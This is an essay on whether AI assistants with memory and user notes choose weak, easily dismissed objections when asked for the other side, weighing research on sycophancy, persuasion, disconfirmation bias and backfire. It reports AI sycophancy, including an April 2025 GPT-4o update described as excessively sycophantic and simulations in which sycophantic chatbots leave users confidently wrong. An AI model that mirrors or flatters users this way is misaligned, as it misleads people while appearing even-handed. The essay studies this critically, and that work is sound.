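# When AI assistants choose objections to suit what a user already believes

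## How an assistant comes to choose objections for one person

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and write text in reply. People use them to test their own opinions by asking questions such as "what is the case against my view?" An objection is an argument or a piece of evidence against a view the user holds. Most views that people argue about have dozens of objections, but an answer of ordinary length has room for three or four, so an assistant has to select among them even when it knows nothing about the user.

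An assistant often has some idea of what a user believes. It may have notes from earlier conversations, and the question itself usually contains hints. Tailoring, also called personalization, means changing a response to suit what the assistant knows or guesses about the user. The worry is that an assistant with a good picture of someone's beliefs will offer the objections that person can most easily dismiss. The user then feels even-handed for having asked for and heard the other side, while their belief stays the same or gets firmer. Avi Staiman and Hong Zhou raise this possibility in a 2026 essay for The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. They argue that a model that has learned a researcher's preferred format may go on to choose evidence, caveats and objections through a frame it learned from the same researcher. They write mainly as heavy users and designers of such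 tools, so the essay is better evidence that people have this worry than that the problem is common.

### One user and three objections

Suppose a user tells an assistant that eating meat is permissible because animals lack complex thought, and then asks for the other side. Among the many objections available are these:

- Objection A: human infants lack complex thought too, and they still count morally.
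- Objection B: raising animals for meat has a large climate cost.
- Objection C: "Meat is murder."

Objection A challenges the user's reason. The user's argument relies on an unstated premise, roughly that a being without complex thought has no claim against being killed for food. Infants also lack complex thought, and almost nobody accepts the conclusion in their case. The user can drop the premise, repair it by adding that infants will think one day or that membership of the human species is what matters, or accept that infants have no claim against being killed for food. The repairs have defenders, and Objection A does not refute the user outright, but the user cannot keep the reason exactly as first stated.

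Objection B is a serious argument. If eating meat harms the climate enough, it may be wrong regardless of what cows think or feel. But the user can accept every figure and still believe that animals do not matter because they cannot think. The user might even eat less beef and remain fully confident in that belief.

Objection C takes one line to answer. Murder means the wrongful killing of a person, and the dispute is about whether a cow is anything like a person.

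Suppose three assistants each set out the user's position fairly in one paragraph, follow it with "however" and an objection of the same length, and close by saying that thoughtful people disagree. The answers look equally balanced. The assistant that chose the infants objection has raised a problem for the user's position. The one that chose climate has in effect changed the subject, though to one worth discussing. The one that chose the slogan has given the user something easy to refute, and perhaps the impression that the other side has little to offer. A user who sees only one of these answers can't easily tell which kind it is, because that would require knowing what the assistant left out.

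Climate can still be a good objection to eating meat, because whether an objection is on target depends on the person's reason. If the user had said that eating meat is fine because it harms no other human being, the climate objection would have addressed that reason, unlike the infants objection. One answer also cannot establish tailoring. An assistant might give the climate objection to everyone who asks about meat, simply because so many people write about it. The assistant is tailoring its objection only if it would have given a different one to a user with a different reason or history.

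### What instructions to be balanced leave open

Developers tell their assistants to be fair. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asks the assistant to present the "strongest arguments for each position" on contested topics, and to give each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence behind it. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI revised the document again on August 18, 2026, partly to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

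The word "strongest" would rule out the slogan, at least on paper, but it does not decide between the objection about infants and the one about climate. An argument can be the strongest in general, because it persuades many people and has good data behind it, without addressing a particular user's reason for their view. An assistant that gave the climate objection to the user who had talked about complex thought would arguably still comply in full.

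One of OpenAI's own examples shows the same gap. A user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind," and the approved reply is a list of points that starts with the funding of public services. That is a reasonable reply to somebody who thinks taxes buy nothing of value. It does much less for somebody who thinks taxation takes property without consent. (The imaginary user gives no reason at all, so there was nothing to aim at. OpenAI included the example to show that the assistant should argue when asked to, instead of declining.)

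Other parts of the document are more relevant to the problem. OpenAI treats selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as ways of steering a user, but it forbids them in the context of an assistant pursuing its own agenda, and an assistant that picks soft objections to suit the user is hardly doing that. OpenAI also forbids deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. The infants objection might qualify, but every answer omits most of the objections that exist, and it is unclear what "deliberately" means for a language model. Objectivity is also only a default, which users and developers can change to match preferred viewpoints. OpenAI limits this where people expect objectivity, as in ChatGPT itself, but the limit covers biases introduced by third parties, not by the user.

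The published tests of balance work in similar ways. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, uses a method called Paired Prompts, in which it sends a model requests on one topic from opposing political perspectives and checks whether the responses differ. The trade outlet eWeek reports in *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* that graders check whether both requests get equally detailed help, whether the model refuses, and whether it acknowledges objections, treating words such as "however" and "although" as signs that it does. In a 2026 update on its election safeguards, Anthropic explains that a model would score poorly if it defended one position at length and gave the other a single sentence. It reports scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

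Those are high marks for the presence and proportion of opposing material, and all three imaginary assistants would probably earn them too. Telling the assistants apart would require comparing two users who hold the same view for different reasons, whereas Paired Prompts compares requests from opposite sides. This is only a minor criticism, since the test was designed for something else. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic acknowledged there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it.

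### The user model

To fit an objection to a person, an assistant needs information about that person. The user model is whatever information it has stored or inferred. Sometimes this is a single sentence. The meat-eater gave the assistant the most useful fact, the reason for the view, while asking the question. An assistant can also use less direct cues. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) reviews earlier research in which language models inferred users' age, gender, education and income from their topics and word choice.

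Other parts of the user model persist after the conversation ends. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users write custom instructions to tell ChatGPT what it should know and how it should respond. When saved memories began in April 2024, ChatGPT wrote them mostly in response to a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a year later the company added a background process that compiles memories from the chat history without any request, and in 2026 it rebuilt the whole system around that process. The user model can now include opinions that the user mentioned only in passing.

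Karadal and Keküllüoğlu give a rare example of such a note. They wanted ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, to remember the political views of an invented user. It saved nothing when they repeated bare statements of opinion up to ten times. They then discussed abortion with it, giving reasons and answering its questions, and after eight prompts ChatGPT saved a paragraph. The note recorded that the user strongly supports abortion rights because the user believes women should decide for themselves whether to become mothers, and that others, particularly men in power, should not decide for them. This is a single case, and the memory system has since changed, but a note like this contains what an assistant would need to choose an objection that addresses a user's reasons or one that avoids them.

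The user model normally reaches the assistant as text. *Context Engineering for Personalization*, OpenAI's guide for developers, illustrates the process with a travel-booking assistant. The developer stores a profile and a list of notes outside the language model. At the start of a session, the software inserts both into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. During the session, the assistant writes down new preferences. Afterward, a separate job merges these into the long-term notes, removes duplicates and resolves conflicts, and the next session starts from the result. OpenAI calls merging the most error-prone step, partly because it can turn a noisy or speculative signal into a lasting fact. For example, a user who argued for eating meat only as practice could be recorded as believing in it. Microsoft documents a similar design,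 in which a component stores user information and adds personalization instructions before each run.

In this arrangement, nobody retrains the language model for each user, but the same model can answer differently when given different notes. Users can check for this by asking the same question with and without the notes, which ChatGPT's unpersonalized temporary chat makes possible. Reading the notes is a weaker check. OpenAI lets users review a summary of what ChatGPT remembers and sometimes shows the sources behind a response, but warns that these may not include every factor that shaped it. Memory can also influence ChatGPT's web searches, as when a dietary preference refines a search for restaurants. If a remembered opinion about meat refined a search for arguments about meat in the same way, the selection of objections would begin with the search, before the assistant had any to choose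 from.

### Style, substance and sycophancy

An assistant can tailor the style of an objection by changing its tone, length or illustrations without changing the argument. It can also tailor the substance by changing which objection it raises, how strong a version it presents, and which of the user's reasons it addresses. Staiman and Zhou want systems to keep the two separate and to make the separation visible enough to audit. Current designs do not necessarily do this. In OpenAI's travel example, the profile lists a "concise and friendly" tone beside a preference for aisle seats, and the model receives both together.

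The line between illustration and substance is harder to draw for arguments than for airline seats. Replacing the infant in the infants objection with an adult who has permanently lost the capacity for complex thought makes the objection stronger, because the reply that infants will think one day no longer answers it. The replacement therefore changes the substance of the objection, even though it looks like a change of illustration.

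Tailoring the substance of an answer isn't always a fault either. In one Model Spec example, a user asks for the roster of "the Giants", a name that several teams share, and OpenAI approves of an assistant that remembers the user is a San Francisco fan and lists that team. An assistant also tailors its answer when it picks the infants objection because of the reason the user gave. It needs the same knowledge of the user to find an objection that challenges their view as to find one that doesn't.

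A commonly suspected reason an assistant would choose objections to suit a user is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or mirror the user at the expense of accuracy or independence. The Model Spec forbids sycophancy, but *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms and measures both using people's real chat histories. Agreement sycophancy is excessive affirmation or flattery. Perspective sycophancy is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint, and it can occur without any endorsement, as when a model describes a news article from a conservative reader's perspective without saying that the reader is right.

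Choosing a soft objection is closer to perspective sycophancy. The assistant with the slogan openly disagrees with its user, so a test that counts agreement would miss the problem. Asking for more disagreement may not help much. Staiman and Zhou warn that a standing instruction such as "challenge my assumptions" can become a ritual that produces a paragraph of mild caveats. How much mirroring is excessive is partly a question of values, as Jain and colleagues concede, so measurement alone will not settle it.

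### Holding in place and hardening

The weaker form of entrenchment is holding in place, where the user's view shifts less than a fair set of objections would have shifted it. The stronger form is hardening, where the user ends up more certain or more extreme than before seeing the objections. Researchers usually call hardening "backfire" or "attitude polarization".

In an invented example, the meat-eater starts out 80% confident that eating meat is permissible, and a fair set of objections would bring this down to 65%. If the assistant's chosen objections bring it down to 78%, the user has been held in place. If confidence rises to 88%, the user has hardened. In general, *p* is the user's confidence beforehand, *f* is what it would be after a fair set, and *t* is what it is after the tailored set. When a fair set would have lowered confidence, so that *f* is below *p*, the user is held in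 place without hardening if *t* is above *f* but no higher than *p*, and hardens if *t* is above *p*. Tailoring can also help, in which case *t* is below *f*.

Testing for hardening requires different evidence from testing for holding in place. To look for hardening, a researcher can ask people how confident they are, show them the objections and ask again, ideally with a comparison group that sees no objections. That design would not detect holding in place, because the user who went from 80% to 78% would count as a small success. Detecting the other 13 points that the user would have moved with the fair set requires another group of similar people who receive that set. A study could therefore find that hardening is rare or absent without showing whether tailored objections hold people in place. Hardening also need not result from the assistant's choice of objections, since a fair set might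 provoke it in someone prone to motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion.

Holding in place is also the harder of the two to measure, because its size depends on which objections count as a fair set. The fair set could be whatever the assistant would say with no user model, or the objections that well-informed opponents of the view would pick themselves. If the assistant gives every stranger the climate objection and gives the meat-eater the same one, there is no holding in place by the first standard, but there might be a good deal by the second. The result also depends on which belief is measured. After the climate objection, the user's confidence that eating meat is permissible could fall to 65%, as far as a fair set would have moved it, while their confidence that animals do not count because they cannot think stays at 80%. Researchers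 who asked only about the first belief would conclude that the user had a fair hearing, while those who asked only about the second would conclude that the answer had not moved the user at all.

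## Three views of tailored objections

Published work supports three views of how tailored objections affect a user's beliefs. One is that they entrench the beliefs, another is that they make little difference, and a third is that objections work only if they are tailored. Few of the researchers behind these views were writing about assistants that choose objections, so their arguments need some adapting.

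### Tailoring entrenches

In an essay for The Scholarly Kitchen, Staiman and Zhou worry that AI research assistants could create "a highly personalized form of confirmation bias". Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favor evidence that fits what one already believes. They compare the effect to a social media feed that shows people more of what they have clicked on, but think it is harder to notice because the assistant can write something new in the researcher's own language. Giving the assistant access to the literature only partly solves the problem, because it can still phrase its searches in the researcher's terms, rank supportive papers first and miss work that uses other vocabulary.

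This is a worry more than an argument. To get from it to the conclusion that tailoring entrenches beliefs, one needs four premises:

1. Assistants can infer what users believe, and why, well enough to tell which objections they will easily dismiss.
2. Something, such as training on users' approval, pushes assistants toward those objections.
3. Which objections users see changes what they end up believing.
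4. Users cannot detect the selection, or cannot correct for it.

If all four hold, people who ask to hear the other side will end up more attached to their view than if they had heard a fair set of objections.

The premise about inference requires fairly little. The meat-eater's question included the reason for the view. Even a bare opinion may be enough. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) studies how people come to hold false beliefs with great confidence, using a computer model in which the assistant picks whichever reply best supports what the user has just said.

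The premise that something favors soft objections doesn't assume that anyone intends this. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Chandra and colleagues point out that people often rate agreeable answers highly. The assistant they simulate has no goal of convincing the user of anything in particular. Even a version that can choose only among true statements, which they call a factual sycophant, leaves some users confident in something false. If asked for objections, such an assistant would presumably choose the true one that does the least damage to the user's view. For the meat-eater, that could well be the objection about climate.

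It is less clear that approval pushes assistants this way without limit. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had people discuss decisions with an ordinary chatbot and with one instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable. But the ordinary one already favored the user's side, so it may have given people as much validation as they wanted. Someone who has explicitly asked for objections might also approve of a hard one. Approval could then explain why assistants are somewhat soft on their users without implying that they will become softer.

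The last two premises work together. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that a perfectly rational person will grow too confident if an assistant picks evidence to fit the person's hypothesis and the person takes it for a fair sample. This requires no motivated reasoning. They have supporting evidence in mind, but an objection, which is supposed to count against the user's view, can have the same effect if it is weak and the user takes it to be the best available.

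Suppose the meat-eater is 80% confident that eating meat is permissible and asks for the best objection. The user expects the assistant to find a serious one 90% of the time if eating meat is wrong, but only 50% of the time if it is permissible. (These numbers are invented.) The assistant comes back with "Meat is murder", which the user does not count as serious. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, the user's confidence should now be

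(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.95.

The user has moved from 80% to 95% confidence by reasoning correctly from a false assumption about how the assistant chose its objection. A user who knew that the assistant would have produced the slogan in either case would learn nothing from it and stay at 80%, which is why the entrenchment argument needs the premise about detection. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, users who knew that an assistant might be sycophantic, but not whether it was in a given case, fared better than users without that knowledge but remained vulnerable.

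### Tailoring matters little

The skeptical view draws mainly on the political scientist Alexander Coppock. In a draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) argues that persuasive information moves people in the same direction and by about the same amount, however far apart they started. In the strong form of the thesis, the effect is identical for everyone. He considers that form trivially easy to falsify, but thinks the differences between groups are rarely large enough to matter politically. The weak form is that backlash, his term for hardening, does not occur. In the published book, Coppock (2022) is slightly more cautious, describing backfire as "rare to nonexistent".

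The other support comes from attempts to improve on generic messages. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no significant advantage for political messages that GPT-4 wrote with information about the individual reader. Put together, the skeptical argument runs as follows:

1. People who read an argument move toward it by small and similar amounts, whatever they believed before.
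2. Messages for a particular reader persuade about as well as messages for anybody.
3. An assistant that fits objections to a user's beliefs will therefore leave the user roughly where other objections would have left them.

If this is right, most of the premise that selection changes beliefs is wrong, and it matters much less whether assistants favor soft objections.

Skeptics can also argue that the effects are small. Coppock puts the typical effect of something like an opinion article at around five percentage points, of which a third to a half remains after ten days. The example in which a fair set of objections took the meat-eater from 80% to 65% assumed an effect about three times as large. If a fair set would only have brought the user down to 75%, then replacing it with objections that had no effect would make a difference of five points at first and about two points ten days later.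 The difference could grow over many conversations, but only slowly.

Another skeptical point rests on Coppock's distinction between disliking a message and being unmoved by it. He imagines a progressive whose uncle argues for a border wall over Thanksgiving dinner. The progressive ends the evening furious with the uncle, but somewhat more supportive of other spending on border security than if the uncle had stayed at home. On this account, the meat-eater might call the climate objection irrelevant and still become slightly less confident. Coppock told Yale Alumni Magazine that the evidence for the common view that people reason their way out of unwelcome information comes from "weak research designs".

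There is an exception at the same imaginary dinner, where support for the wall itself falls slightly. Coppock attributes this to a group cue, meaning that the progressive sees what sort of people like the wall and infers that it must be bad. He limits his claim to information and excludes group cues. "Meat is murder" contains very little information and a strong cue about who is speaking, so the skeptical view is less reassuring about the slogan than about the other two objections. Tone may matter too. In *The Fairest Test*, a researcher who used a language model to write objections for individual participants reports that mild ones lowered certainty about deeply held issues, while vitriolic ones backfired.

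The skeptical argument has a larger gap. Coppock claims that the same objection moves different people by about the same amount. The entrenchment argument requires that different objections move the same person by different amounts, and both can be true. Perhaps the infants objection lowers everyone's confidence by ten points and the slogan lowers everyone's by one. An assistant that chose the slogan would then leave each user nine points more confident than the infants objection would have, even though no one became more confident than before. The assistant would need to know only which side the user was on, not the user's reasons.

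Hackenburg and Margetts come closer to filling the gap, since they varied the message. But they gave GPT-4 demographic and political facts about readers rather than the readers' reasons for their beliefs, and the messages were meant to persuade. Their result suggests that such facts add little to a good generic message. It does not show how much worse than generic a message could be if its writer, or the training behind it, favored leaving the reader's belief alone. There may be little room to improve on a good generic message but much more room to do worse.

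Some of Coppock's colleagues raise related points in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), an online discussion of the book. Andrew Little notes that the book mostly studies people who see common information, and that people who see different information might diverge. He also argues that motivated reasoning will often weaken the effect of information without reversing it. Diana Mutz observes that information may address aspects of a policy that are relevant to some people and not to others. The climate objection has this problem when it is given to someone whose reason concerns animal minds.

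The skeptics may well be right, then, to doubt that tailored objections harden people's views, but wrong to doubt that they keep those views from changing. Conlon and Schwardmann found a similar pattern for decisions, though not for beliefs. On average, the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial leaning, while the more sycophantic one left them about where they ended up with no chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot didn't make its users more extreme, but they missed some of the shift that the ordinary one produced.

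### Tailoring makes objections work

The remaining view starts from a complaint about untailored objections. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand observe that committed believers in a conspiracy theory often know a great deal about it, much of it wrong, and can outargue skeptics. Two believers in the same theory may also rely on quite different evidence, so a general rebuttal will miss what a particular believer finds convincing. A language model has broad knowledge and can respond to whatever evidence the person brings up.

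Costello and colleagues contrast this with an older explanation of why debunking fails, on which conspiracy theories satisfy psychological needs, for instance for certainty or for a feeling of uniqueness. If people believe because they need to, facts should hardly help. If earlier rebuttals simply missed, better-aimed ones should. Their argument, applied to objections generally, has four steps:

1. People who share a belief often hold it for different reasons.
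2. An objection that ignores a person's reasons gives that person little cause to reconsider.
3. An assistant that knows the reasons can answer them.
4. People will often revise a belief when they get a good answer to their reasons for it.

Dialogues that followed this plan reduced belief in the chosen conspiracy theory by about a fifth on average, although Costello and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to confirm how they did so. On this view, the user model is an asset. An assistant that ignored the meat-eater's remark about complex thought, perhaps to stay neutral, would discard the most useful information it had.

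This view has much in common with the entrenchment view. An assistant needs the same knowledge to find the objection that would move the meat-eater most as to avoid it, and Staiman and Zhou fear that assistants will be pushed toward avoiding it. Both views also assume that the choice of objection has a strong effect on users, and a better model of the user would increase both the possible benefit and the possible harm. Evidence that tailored objections change minds would count against the skeptics, but it would not show that everyday tailoring is safe. Costello and colleagues concede that without guardrails, similar models might talk people into dubious beliefs. They say a key open question is whether rational persuasion by AI works as well for false claims as for true ones.

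The disagreement is about what aim guides the assistant's choice of objections, and therefore about whether anything favors soft ones. Costello and colleagues set the aim in their own dialogues by instructing the model to persuade people out of the belief. An everyday assistant usually has no such instruction. It has a request for the other side, notes about the user, a general directive to be objective, and habits from its training. An optimist can argue that the request and the directive are enough to make it look for objections that engage the user's reasons. Staiman and Zhou doubt this, at least once the assistant has accumulated many notes. Both sides might be right about different situations, since the same model could choose demanding objections when told to persuade and comfortable ones without that instruction.

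### What each view predicts for the meat-eater

The predictions are easiest to tell apart if we add a second user. This user is also 80% confident that eating meat is permissible, but one reason they give is that it harms no other human being, so the objection that challenges their reasoning is the one about climate. Suppose an assistant has notes on both users, and each asks it for the case against their view.

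If tailoring entrenches beliefs, the assistant will tend to give the climate objection to the user who talked about complex thought and the infants objection to the user who talked about harm. Each objection is serious but doesn't address that user's reason. Both users might end at 78%, or above 80% if they conclude that this was the best the other side could do. Swapping the two objections would lower both figures further. Turning off the assistant's memory and asking without giving a reason might also lower them.

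If tailoring makes objections work, the assignment is reversed, so the first user gets the objection about infants and the second gets the one about climate. Both users might fall to 65%. If an assistant didn't have the notes or the stated reasons and gave everyone the climate objection, it would work well on the second user but have little effect on the first.

If tailoring hardly matters, it makes little difference which user gets which objection. Both users drop a few points, perhaps to 75%, and swapping the objections or clearing the notes barely changes the figures. If nobody rises above 80%, but users who get the objection that misses drop only to 78% while the others drop to 65%, the result would fit Coppock's claim about backlash. It would still count against the skeptics on whether objections can hold users in place.

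## What people do with arguments against their own view

Each of these predictions depends on what the user does with an objection. Psychologists and political scientists have studied this since at least the 1970s, mostly with arguments they wrote or picked themselves. They report that people rate arguments against their views as weaker than arguments that support them, put more effort into refuting the opposing arguments, and sometimes end up more convinced of what they already believed. The evidence for the first two findings is much stronger than the evidence for the third, though accounts of this research often don't distinguish between them.

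### The capital punishment study

In the classic experiment, *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave 48 undergraduates, some in favor of capital punishment and some against it, the same two purported studies. One seemed to show that the death penalty deters murder, and the other that it does not. According to Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, the students read a short account of each study's design and findings, then criticisms of the study, then rebuttals of the criticisms.

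Students on both sides found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and Lord and colleagues report that the students' beliefs shifted to match. Both groups had read the same material, yet they said their views had moved further apart. The proposed explanation was that people accept welcome evidence at face value and look for flaws in unwelcome evidence, so mixed evidence leaves both sides feeling supported.

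Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, point out that Lord and colleagues asked students whether their attitudes had become more extreme, instead of measuring the attitudes before and after. This is a problem because someone who has just spent several minutes finding fault with the other side's study may feel more convinced even if their attitude hasn't changed. In four follow-up studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found substantial bias in how people judged essays on two controversial issues, and they found polarization on capital punishment when people reported their own change. But Taber and Lodge list this work among several attempts that failed to find polarization with direct measures.

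Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, suggest that two different changes had been counted as one. Some people move from a moderate position to a more extreme one, which is what hardening means here. Others move from neutral to moderate, perhaps because they had not thought about the question before. Kuhn and Lao conclude that hardening after mixed evidence happens, but not often. A later study, *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and Its Antithesis* (2010), gave 187 undergraduates information on only one side of the death penalty debate and measured their views before and after. On average, opponents became less opposed, and supporters' views did not change significantly.

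### Harsher ratings and harder scrutiny

According to Edwards and Smith, reading an argument automatically brings related prior beliefs to mind. If the argument conflicts with those beliefs, people deliberately search their memory for material that would undermine it, and whatever they find goes into their final judgment. If the argument fits their beliefs, they skip the search. This tendency to examine arguments against one's view harder than arguments for it is called disconfirmation bias.

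Unlike its rivals, Edwards and Smith's account predicts that people will take longer to evaluate arguments against their view than arguments for it, and will have more thoughts in response, most of them refutations. If people rated opposing arguments harshly only because most of what they remember supports their own side, they should have about as many thoughts in response to either kind of argument.

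Fifty-four students took part in Edwards and Smith's first experiment. They read one argument for and one against each of seven positions, such as abolishing the death penalty or allowing gay couples to adopt. The researchers gave each argument a single premise and a conclusion, and wrote it to be moderately strong but refutable. One was, in effect, that the death penalty should stay because executing a person ensures that he or she will never commit another crime. The instructions told students to judge only whether the conclusion followed from the premise, not whether they believed it. On five of the seven issues, students with clear views nevertheless rated the arguments against their views about half as strong as the arguments on their side, and took significantly longer to read the opposing arguments.

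Afterward, the students had three minutes to write down their thoughts on one of the two conclusions on each issue. On the same five issues, students who disagreed with the conclusion wrote significantly more refutations than students who agreed with it. The other two issues, death sentences for minors and blood alcohol checks, showed neither the rating effect nor the reading effect, and Edwards and Smith note that students had generally found some of those arguments weak. They did not measure the students' beliefs again at the end, so the results show how people handle arguments but not whether their beliefs harden.

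If this account is right, an assistant's choice of objection could matter a good deal, because having a reply already in memory protects a belief. The meat-eater has very likely heard "Meat is murder" before and knows how to answer it, but may search for a reply to the infants objection and find no good one. An assistant that has argued with the user in earlier conversations would have seen which replies the user has ready.

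The bias also doesn't seem to make people unable to tell good arguments from bad ones. Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, asked people to judge one-sentence arguments about spanking and television violence. They used signal detection theory to measure separately how well people distinguished sound arguments from unsound ones and how readily they called an argument sound. People who believed a claim more readily called an argument for it sound, but in the first experiment their beliefs did not predict how well they distinguished sound arguments from unsound ones. If this holds for objections, the meat-eater will be less ready to call any of them sound but will still see that the one about infants is better than the slogan.

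Taber and Lodge found similar biases with longer arguments from real politics. In two studies at Stony Brook University, with 126 and 136 students, each student rated four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action. The arguments came from party platforms and groups such as the National Rifle Association. Taber and Lodge edited them to be about equally complex and repeatedly told the students to put their feelings aside.

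Students with strong views and students who knew a lot about politics still rated their own side's arguments as stronger. They also spent 25 to 50% longer reading opposing arguments, while the difference across all students was only a second or two. Students with little political knowledge and weak views spent longer reading arguments they agreed with. In the second study, students listed their thoughts about some of the arguments. They had more thoughts about opposing arguments than friendly ones, and almost all of their thoughts about opposing arguments were disparaging.

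Taber and Lodge also had students choose eight arguments to read from a board of 16, where each argument was hidden and labeled only by its source. The most knowledgeable students picked arguments from their own side 70 to 75% of the time, despite being asked to be even-handed. A user who asks an assistant for the other side is going against this habit. An assistant that chooses objections to suit the user's beliefs could make the selection one-sided again, and this would be harder to notice because the user, unlike the students, has no board showing the unopened arguments.

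### The dispute over backfire

Taber and Lodge measured attitudes before and after, using six questions instead of one, and found that some students' attitudes hardened. They used regression to compare each student's later position with the earlier one. A slope of 1 would mean that differences between students stayed the same size, and a slope above 1 would mean that students had moved further apart. Among the most politically knowledgeable third, the slope after rating arguments on affirmative action was 1.27, so two of these students who began 10 points apart would, on average, have finished nearly 13 points apart. Attitudes hardened among students who rated the arguments with more bias but not among the more even-handed ones, which fits the idea that harsh scrutiny causes the hardening.

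This is the best of the older evidence for hardening, but the groups contained only about 40 students each. On gun control, the slopes for the most knowledgeable students and for those with the strongest views were statistically significant only at the 10% level, a lenient threshold. Unlike someone who asks an assistant only for objections, the students also read four arguments for their own side along with the four against it, and the supporting arguments may have caused some or all of the hardening.

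The name "backfire effect" comes from Nyhan and Reifler (2010), who found that correcting misinformation made some strongly committed people more confident in it. Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, review later studies that looked for the effect in larger samples. Wood and Porter (2019) tested 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,000 participants and failed to reproduce it. Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment, and by Velez and Liu's account found no evidence that views hardened in any of them. They ran one of these experiments, which used information about gun safety, days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Coppock's later book, the main support for the skeptical view of tailoring, reached a similar conclusion from a wide range of survey experiments.

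In an experiment by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), which Velez and Liu cite, messages lost little of their effect when people learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Biden, opposed the message. Coppock excluded group cues from his claim, but this result makes it less likely that hardening would reappear once they are added.

Wood and Porter's result is less relevant to assistants than its size suggests, because they studied corrections to factual claims. A person can accept a corrected figure and keep the opinion it was supposed to support, as the meat-eater can with figures about the climate. Those who think counterarguments harden people's views have also argued for decades that people defend only the beliefs they care about, and an issue can dominate the news without mattering much to a particular participant.

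### Objections to people's most deeply held positions

Velez and Liu designed their experiments to answer that reply. In *The Fairest Test*, Velez recalls training at Stony Brook, where motivated reasoning was close to an official doctrine, and then feeling disloyal as his own results kept going against it. He wanted to give the theory the most generous test possible, which meant asking each person what they cared about and writing arguments to match. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, made that practical.

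Participants named a political issue they cared deeply about and stated their position. GPT-3 turned each answer into a one-sentence statement and wrote arguments about it. Participants rated how much they agreed with the statement. The answers covered 66 topics across the first three experiments, and no topic accounted for more than a quarter of them. In the second experiment, 76% of participants said they had held their position for more than four years. The tailoring was limited because GPT-3 received only each participant's position, not a full account of their reasons.

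The first two experiments used one-sentence arguments. Participants read four that supported their position, four that opposed it, or two of each, and wrote their thoughts about each one. Velez and Liu asked some participants to focus on whether the statements were true, and others to think about whether the statements fit their existing beliefs, an instruction that should have encouraged motivated reasoning. In the third experiment, participants read either a passionate but civil paragraph opposing their position or, as a placebo, an unrelated, news-like text. The last two experiments introduced vitriolic arguments. For example, a participant who wanted free public college read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to "stop expecting handouts".

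| Experiment | Objections | Strength or extremity of the position | Certainty or willingness to defend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,782 people analyzed) | Four sentences, or two mixed with two supporting ones | No detectable change | Mostly no change; a drop of 0.88 points out of 100 in one comparison |
| 2 (1,137 people analyzed) | As in experiment 1, a week after the first survey | No detectable change | Drops of up to 0.18 points on a nine-point scale |
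| 3 (2,000 people recruited) | A civil but passionate paragraph | Drop of 0.51 points on a seven-point scale | No detectable change |
| 4 (2,017 people recruited) | A vitriolic paragraph | Rise of 0.18 points | Rise of 0.19 points |
| 5, civil version | A civil paragraph | Rise of 0.09 points, not significant | Drop of 0.22 points |
| 5, vitriolic version | A vitriolic paragraph | Rise of 0.20 points | No detectable change |

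(The fifth experiment had 1,922 participants across its groups. The comparison was with people who read only supporting arguments in experiments 1 and 2, and with people who read a placebo text in the others.)

In Experiment 1, Velez and Liu measured both how harshly people scrutinized arguments and whether their positions hardened. Participants disparaged about 9% of the arguments when all of them supported their view and about 25% when all of them opposed it. They also spent a little longer on the opposing arguments. Participants therefore showed disconfirmation bias, but on average their positions did not get stronger. This is evidence against the idea that harsh scrutiny naturally leads to hardening.

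The alternative is that views did harden but the scale could not measure it. Participants in experiment 1 started with an average certainty of 97 out of 100, and 71% started at 100. Someone who starts at 100 can only stay there or fall, so the scale will tend to show moderation even if some people have become more committed. Researchers call this a ceiling effect. Velez and Liu used a seven-question certainty scale in experiment 2, but 45% of participants scored the maximum on that too.

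Before experiment 4, the researchers tested four new measures on 338 people and kept two. "Attitude defense" is how willing people are to defend their position in situations such as a public interview or a campus speech. "Attitude extremity" is how much they would sacrifice for it, such as by ending a friendship or going to jail. In experiment 4, about 13% of participants reached the top of the defense scale and fewer than 1% reached the top of the extremity scale. The scales therefore left room for positions to move upward, and they did after vitriol.

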